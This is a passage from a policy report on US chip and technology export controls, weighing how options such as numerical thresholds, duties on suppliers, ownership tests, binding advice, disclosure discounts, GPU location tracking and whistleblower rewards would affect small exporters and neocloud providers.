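BIS could shift some compliance work from small buyers to their suppliers. It already requires chip manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip needs a license. In 2025, Reuters reported that the chip manufacturer TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more over chips that reached a listed Chinese company, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called on BIS to enforce a Biden-era rule that would require chipmakers to check their customers properly.

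A large supplier can afford specialists and pay a fine that would bankrupt a small cloud company. It may also notice that ten of its customers all serve the same Chinese developer, which none of the ten could see alone.

Nvidia has started to impose such duties itself. On November 30, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its free tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also plans to apply the November rule's remote-access limits worldwide. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers must join Nvidia's monitoring program to qualify as official partners. A small neocloud that would never read a BIS rule will probably learn of these duties from its supplier's contract.

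Suppliers have little reason to be fair to small customers. Refusing a neocloud's order costs Nvidia or a big server distributor almost nothing, while filling the wrong one could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. This is probably why some sellers refused to supply any neocloud with Chinese customers, even lawful ones. BIS could reduce such refusals by promising not to penalize a supplier that relied on a neocloud's report of how many chips its Chinese customers use, unless the supplier had reason to doubt the report.

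Small firms might also stop checking customers themselves, as some of the Swiss firms that sold only to other businesses may have done. A rule that moves duties to suppliers should therefore state which duties remain with the small firm. The January 2026 chip rule does this for one task. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* (2026), the exporter has to give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places, including users elsewhere whose parent companies are based in those places. The exporter is responsible for filing this list even though the cloud company is the one that knows who its users are.

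### A 40-person cloud company under two rules

Suppose a 40-person American company has 1,200 H200s in Malaysia and rents 500 of them, with a combined TPP of 7.9 million, to Chinese companies. The company has $4 million left after its debts. If it dropped its Chinese customers, it would have to rent the chips to others at lower prices and lose $300,000 a year. All the costs and probabilities in this example are invented.

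Under the first version of the rule, the company needs a license if it has reason to know that a Chinese customer will use its chips to develop advanced AI. It spends $40,000 a year finding out who owns its customers and $210,000 a year on lawyers and engineers to investigate what its Chinese customers are doing. Even then, there is a 3% chance each year that BIS decides the company should have known more and imposes a fine that takes all $4 million, for an expected cost of $120,000 a year.

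In the second version, the company needs a license only if its Chinese customers use more than 12 million TPP in total. It still spends $40,000 on ownership checks, plus $30,000 to count the chips and send BIS a report every quarter. If it does this, BIS will not fine it for an honest mistake.

Under either rule, the company could instead collect a signed promise from each customer and check nothing. This costs $10,000 a year and carries a 5% chance of losing the $4 million.

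| Response | Yearly cost under the knowledge rule | Yearly cost under the number rule |
|---|---|---|
| Check customers properly and keep them | $370,000 | $70,000 |
| Check ownership and drop the Chinese customers | $340,000 | $340,000 |
| Collect signed promises | $210,000 | $210,000 |

Under the knowledge rule, an owner who cared only about money would comply only on paper. If BIS raised the chance of catching this above about 8%, the owner would drop the Chinese customers rather than start checking them properly. An owner who wanted to obey the law would probably drop them from the start, because that is cheaper and less risky than investigating them. But if the chance of a fine for an honest mistake were 2% instead of 3%, proper checks would be slightly cheaper than dropping the customers.

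Under the number rule, proper checks cost a company the least whenever the chance of catching paper compliance is above 1.5%. The company keeps customers it can legally serve, and BIS learns how many chips those customers use.

The number rule causes trouble when the company buys newer chips. If it replaced the 500 rented H200s with the same number of B200s, its Chinese customers would be using 18 million TPP. The company would have to apply for a license or rent those customers no more than 333 B200s.

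It also leaves a gap that a knowledge rule might close. A Chinese developer could rent 500 H200s from each of ten small companies and get more than six times the threshold without any of the companies needing a license. BIS could spot this if the quarterly reports named the customers and their parent companies, but its staff would have to add up each customer's rentals across the reports.

### Ownership tests

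A company on the Entity List can set up a subsidiary under a new name and buy through it. The affiliates rule would close this route. It adds together listed parties' shares, so if one listed company owns 30% of a distributor and another owns 25%, the distributor is over the rule's 50% limit.

The rule should make evasion harder, but it may also increase unknowing violations. The names of a distributor's shareholders may not be public, so our sensor company could break the rule even after an honest search. It might respond by selling only to customers it already knows.

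BIS could reduce this problem by publishing the affiliates it knows about and protecting small exporters that search a few specified sources and keep a record of the search. Evaders could set up companies too new to appear in any source, but exporters would still have to investigate any red flags they noticed, and BIS could add new affiliates to its list as it found them.

The rule's on-and-off history has also discouraged firms from preparing for it. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS filed an extension only four days earlier, so the rule is now due to return after January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the delay to trade relations with China, which small exporters cannot influence. A company that ignored the November deadline avoided paying for an ownership database before it was needed.

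BIS says it will consider public comments on the rule in future rulemakings, so the rule may change after it returns in January. It was in force for only about six weeks, too short a time to show how small exporters would respond.

### Answers a firm can rely on

BIS regulations set a target of 14 days for classifying a product and 30 days for an advisory opinion, but a firm gets no relief if the agency is late. BIS could promise that if it misses the deadline, a small firm may use its own reasoned classification and will not be penalized if that classification turns out to be wrong. The protection would end when BIS answered.

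This should reduce both unknowing violations and unnecessary exit, as when a company turned down a magnet order because it was unsure of the rules. Advice also needs to be binding because officials make mistakes, such as telling NIH to apply for licenses it did not need. A company that was instead wrongly told it needed no license could have been penalized for exporting without one.

Firms could exploit a deadline by sending in many vague requests and hoping that BIS would miss the deadline on some of them. To prevent this, BIS could limit the promise to a few requests a year from each small firm and withdraw it if the firm left out important facts. It could also exclude sales to China and Russia, where a mistake could do more harm. Even a limited promise would require more licensing staff, but BIS has mostly asked Congress for investigators.

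The evidence for faster answers is mainly firms' own accounts of lost sales. It does not show how many of those sales would have gone ahead if officials had replied within two weeks.

### A stated reward for disclosure

BIS dropped its published discounts, so a firm that reports a violation can't predict how much BIS will take off its fine. If BIS promised to cap the fine for a small firm's first unknowing violation at 10% of the value of the sale, the sensor company's fine for its $50,000 gravity meter would be at most $5,000 instead of $25,000.

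With a 2% chance of detection and the maximum penalty of $374,000, deliberately not reporting has an expected cost of $7,480. The table compares this with the cost of reporting, which includes $370 of staff time.

| | Current ceiling | 10% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reporting without a lawyer | $25,370 | $5,370 |
| Cost of reporting with a $30,000 lawyer | $55,370 | $35,370 |
| Would a calculating owner report? | No | Only without a lawyer |

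The discount therefore works only if the firm can report without paying for a lawyer. A standard form and a promise not to refer honest mistakes to prosecutors might help as much as the discount, although BIS would need the Justice Department to agree to that promise.

The Environmental Protection Agency already has a policy for businesses with 100 or fewer employees. The agency can waive the entire penalty if they find a violation, report it and fix it promptly. Research on the agency's broader Audit Policy is encouraging, but it did not cover small exporters.

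A fixed discount for self-reporting lets a dishonest owner plan a violation and count on the reduced penalty. This is why Kaplow and Shavell recommended setting the penalty for reporting equal to the expected penalty for staying silent. BIS could limit the discount to one violation, take back any profit from the sale, and exclude cases where a manager knew about the rule. An owner would then gain little by planning a violation, while a firm that found an old mistake could still afford to report it.

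### Fines and what could replace them

A fine that takes everything a firm has may put it out of business before it can improve its compliance. BIS could instead set fines as a share of revenue. If the sensor company had $5 million in annual revenue, a 5% fine would be $250,000, which it could probably pay. For Applied Materials, a 5% fine would be more than $1.25 billion, about five times what the company agreed to pay in 2026.

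Scaling fines to revenue would weaken deterrence for small firms. At a 2% chance of detection, the sensor company's expected fine would fall from $20,000 to $5,000. Scaled fines therefore make more sense for honest mistakes than for evasion, where BIS would still need denial orders and criminal referrals. BIS would also have to count the revenue of a firm's owners, or large companies could export through tiny subsidiaries.

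BIS can already replace a fine with training or other compliance measures, which JD Supra describes as conditions of a suspended denial order. These measures should move a firm from unknowing violation or paper compliance toward genuine compliance. But staff may take a course and then work as they did before. An auditor can catch this by checking shipments instead of training certificates, as the USGoBuy case suggests.

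An audit may cost a small firm tens of thousands of dollars, so BIS should probably not demand one for every mistake. It could send an inspector to look at ten recent sales instead. The EPA research on monitoring supports some kind of follow-up.

### Tracking chips after export

If BIS could tell where exported chips were, fewer resellers would risk sending them to China. Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location from server data and how long messages take to arrive, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

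Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a computer in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip and gets a reply one millisecond later, the chip can be at most 100 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make the signal travel faster.

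Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that such location verification methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China. But a chip in Malaysia can serve a Chinese customer remotely, so location tracking helps much less with the November rule on rentals.

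The Chip Security Act would order the Commerce Department to require such a mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, but Nvidia's decision to require its own software at neoclouds makes the claim more believable.

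The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March gives the department up to a year and lets it choose on-site audits instead of electronic tracking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the bill calls these audits "periodic", not random. A company that knows when the inspector is coming can bring the right number of servers back for the day.

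Smugglers can also disconnect a server or refuse to install the software. The software would still help investigators if they followed up on every chip that stopped replying, since an honest data center operator has no reason to hide hundreds of chips. For now, Nvidia's system covers just over 100,000 chips, while SemiAnalysis's estimate implies that at least 750,000 have reached China illegally. Nvidia has not said when its new requirement starts.

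Tracking may help an honest small neocloud. The software is free, and suppliers may be more willing to sell to a firm that can show its chips have stayed in Malaysia.

### Independent testing

The January 2026 chip rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm that H200s and similar chips match the license application before an exporter ships them to China. According to PolicyRisk, the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the companies involved.

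Testing makes it harder to pass off a powerful chip as a weaker one, and it can catch honest mistakes in classification. But it doesn't reveal where a chip goes after it leaves the laboratory, so a seller whose chips pass every test could still supply a customer that resells them to a military buyer.

The cost of testing could fall heavily on small exporters. If each shipment needed a $20,000 test, that would add 0.2% to the price of a $10 million order but more than 6% to the price of a single $320,000 server. BIS could instead test a random sample of small shipments, or pay for the tests itself.

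The rule is in force, but it has produced little evidence so far. BIS expected it to bring in only about 100 more license applications a year, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licenses. Independent testing might be more useful to small chip designers, who could use the test report to convince a factory that their camera chip is not meant for data centers.

### Paying whistleblowers

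Employees often know about violations that no inspector would find, such as a foreign engineer's access to controlled drawings. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay people 10–30% of the fines that result from their reports of export violations. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the defense bill, but this is not one of them. The Treasury Department already has a similar program for sanctions violations, but it pays only when penalties exceed $1 million.

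There is good evidence from health care that rewarding whistleblowers works. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can receive a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. The difference is large, though the kinds of fraud that occur in health care may explain part of it.

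Whistleblower rewards may be less effective at small firms, because a firm with few assets can pay only a small fine. If an export program had copied the Treasury's $1 million penalty threshold for rewards, an employee who reported Luminultra would have received nothing, because the firm's penalty was about $685,000. BIS could solve this by paying a minimum reward from the fines it collects from larger companies.

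It is also hard to stay anonymous in a company of 30 people. If only two employees knew about a shipment, the owner will quickly work out who reported it. If employees go straight to BIS for a reward, an honest owner may never get the chance to fix the problem and disclose it. The Securities and Exchange Commission partly addresses this by giving employees who first report a problem inside their company 120 days to take it to the commission without losing their place in line for a reward.

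Whistleblower rewards would probably mainly affect deliberate evasion. A reseller evading controls needs other people to change labels and fill out false forms, and each of them could earn more by reporting the scheme than by keeping quiet. Unknowing violations are less likely to produce tips because staff usually don't know anything is wrong.

### Advice and shared tools

More outreach should reduce unknowing violations more than any change in penalties would. The Swiss survey and the Coastal case both suggest this, though neither proves it.

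Axelrod, who ran export enforcement until early 2025, encouraged companies to use BIS's many guidance documents but said it was up to industry to build strong compliance programs, according to JD Supra. That works for companies that already read guidance, but BIS has to contact the others itself. If its staff spent half an hour calling each of 5,000 small exporters, the calls would take 2,500 hours, less than two people's work for a year. BIS could use export filings to choose whom to call, starting with firms that have just made their first sale to a high-risk destination.

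Better tools could also lower the cost of compliance. BIS's free screening list covers names but not ownership, so small firms have to pay for ownership data or search for it themselves. BIS could add known affiliates to the list and let firms save a dated record of each search. CSIS's *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security* argues that BIS must use every available tool to increase its enforcement capacity. The affiliate data would also help investigators, who are looking for many of the same companies as exporters are.

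A shared tool might encourage managers to run the search, save the result and ignore other warning signs. To discourage this, the tool could ask a few questions about the sale, such as whether the buyer has refused installation, and tell the manager to contact BIS if the answers look suspicious. The tool could also show evaders which of their companies BIS has identified, but they can already look up their companies on the Entity List, and BIS could leave out companies it is still investigating.

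BIS has been moving in the other direction, and it has not announced an outreach program aimed at small firms.

### Comparing the choices

| Choice | Expected effect on small firms | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical thresholds with a list of required checks | Fewer unknowing violations; more products designed to stay just under the limit | Moderate, from chips and encryption |
| Small-quantity exceptions | Less exit; some evasion through split orders | Weak, since BIS never applied the main example |
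| Duties on chip makers and large cloud providers | Fewer unknowing violations, but more exit when suppliers refuse lawful business | Moderate, from suppliers' reactions in November 2026 |
| Ownership tests | Less evasion through subsidiaries; more unknowing violations and exit without better data | Weak, from six weeks in force |
| Fast, binding answers | Fewer unknowing violations and lost sales | Moderate, mostly from firms' own accounts |
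| Stated discount for disclosure | More reports of honest mistakes if firms don't need a lawyer | Moderate, from environmental regulation |
| Fines scaled to revenue | More small firms survive a penalty; weaker deterrence of evasion | Weak, mostly theory |
| Audits and training in place of fines | More genuine compliance if someone checks real shipments | Moderate, from a few cases and environmental regulation |
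| Location verification | Less evasion through resale; little effect on illegal rentals | Moderate for the technology, weak for firms' behavior |
| Independent testing | Fewer mislabeled chips; no effect on later resale | Weak, since few tested chips have shipped |
| Whistleblower rewards | Less deliberate evasion | Moderate, from corporate fraud |
| Outreach and shared screening tools | Fewer unknowing violations; little effect on evasion | Moderate, from one survey and individual cases |
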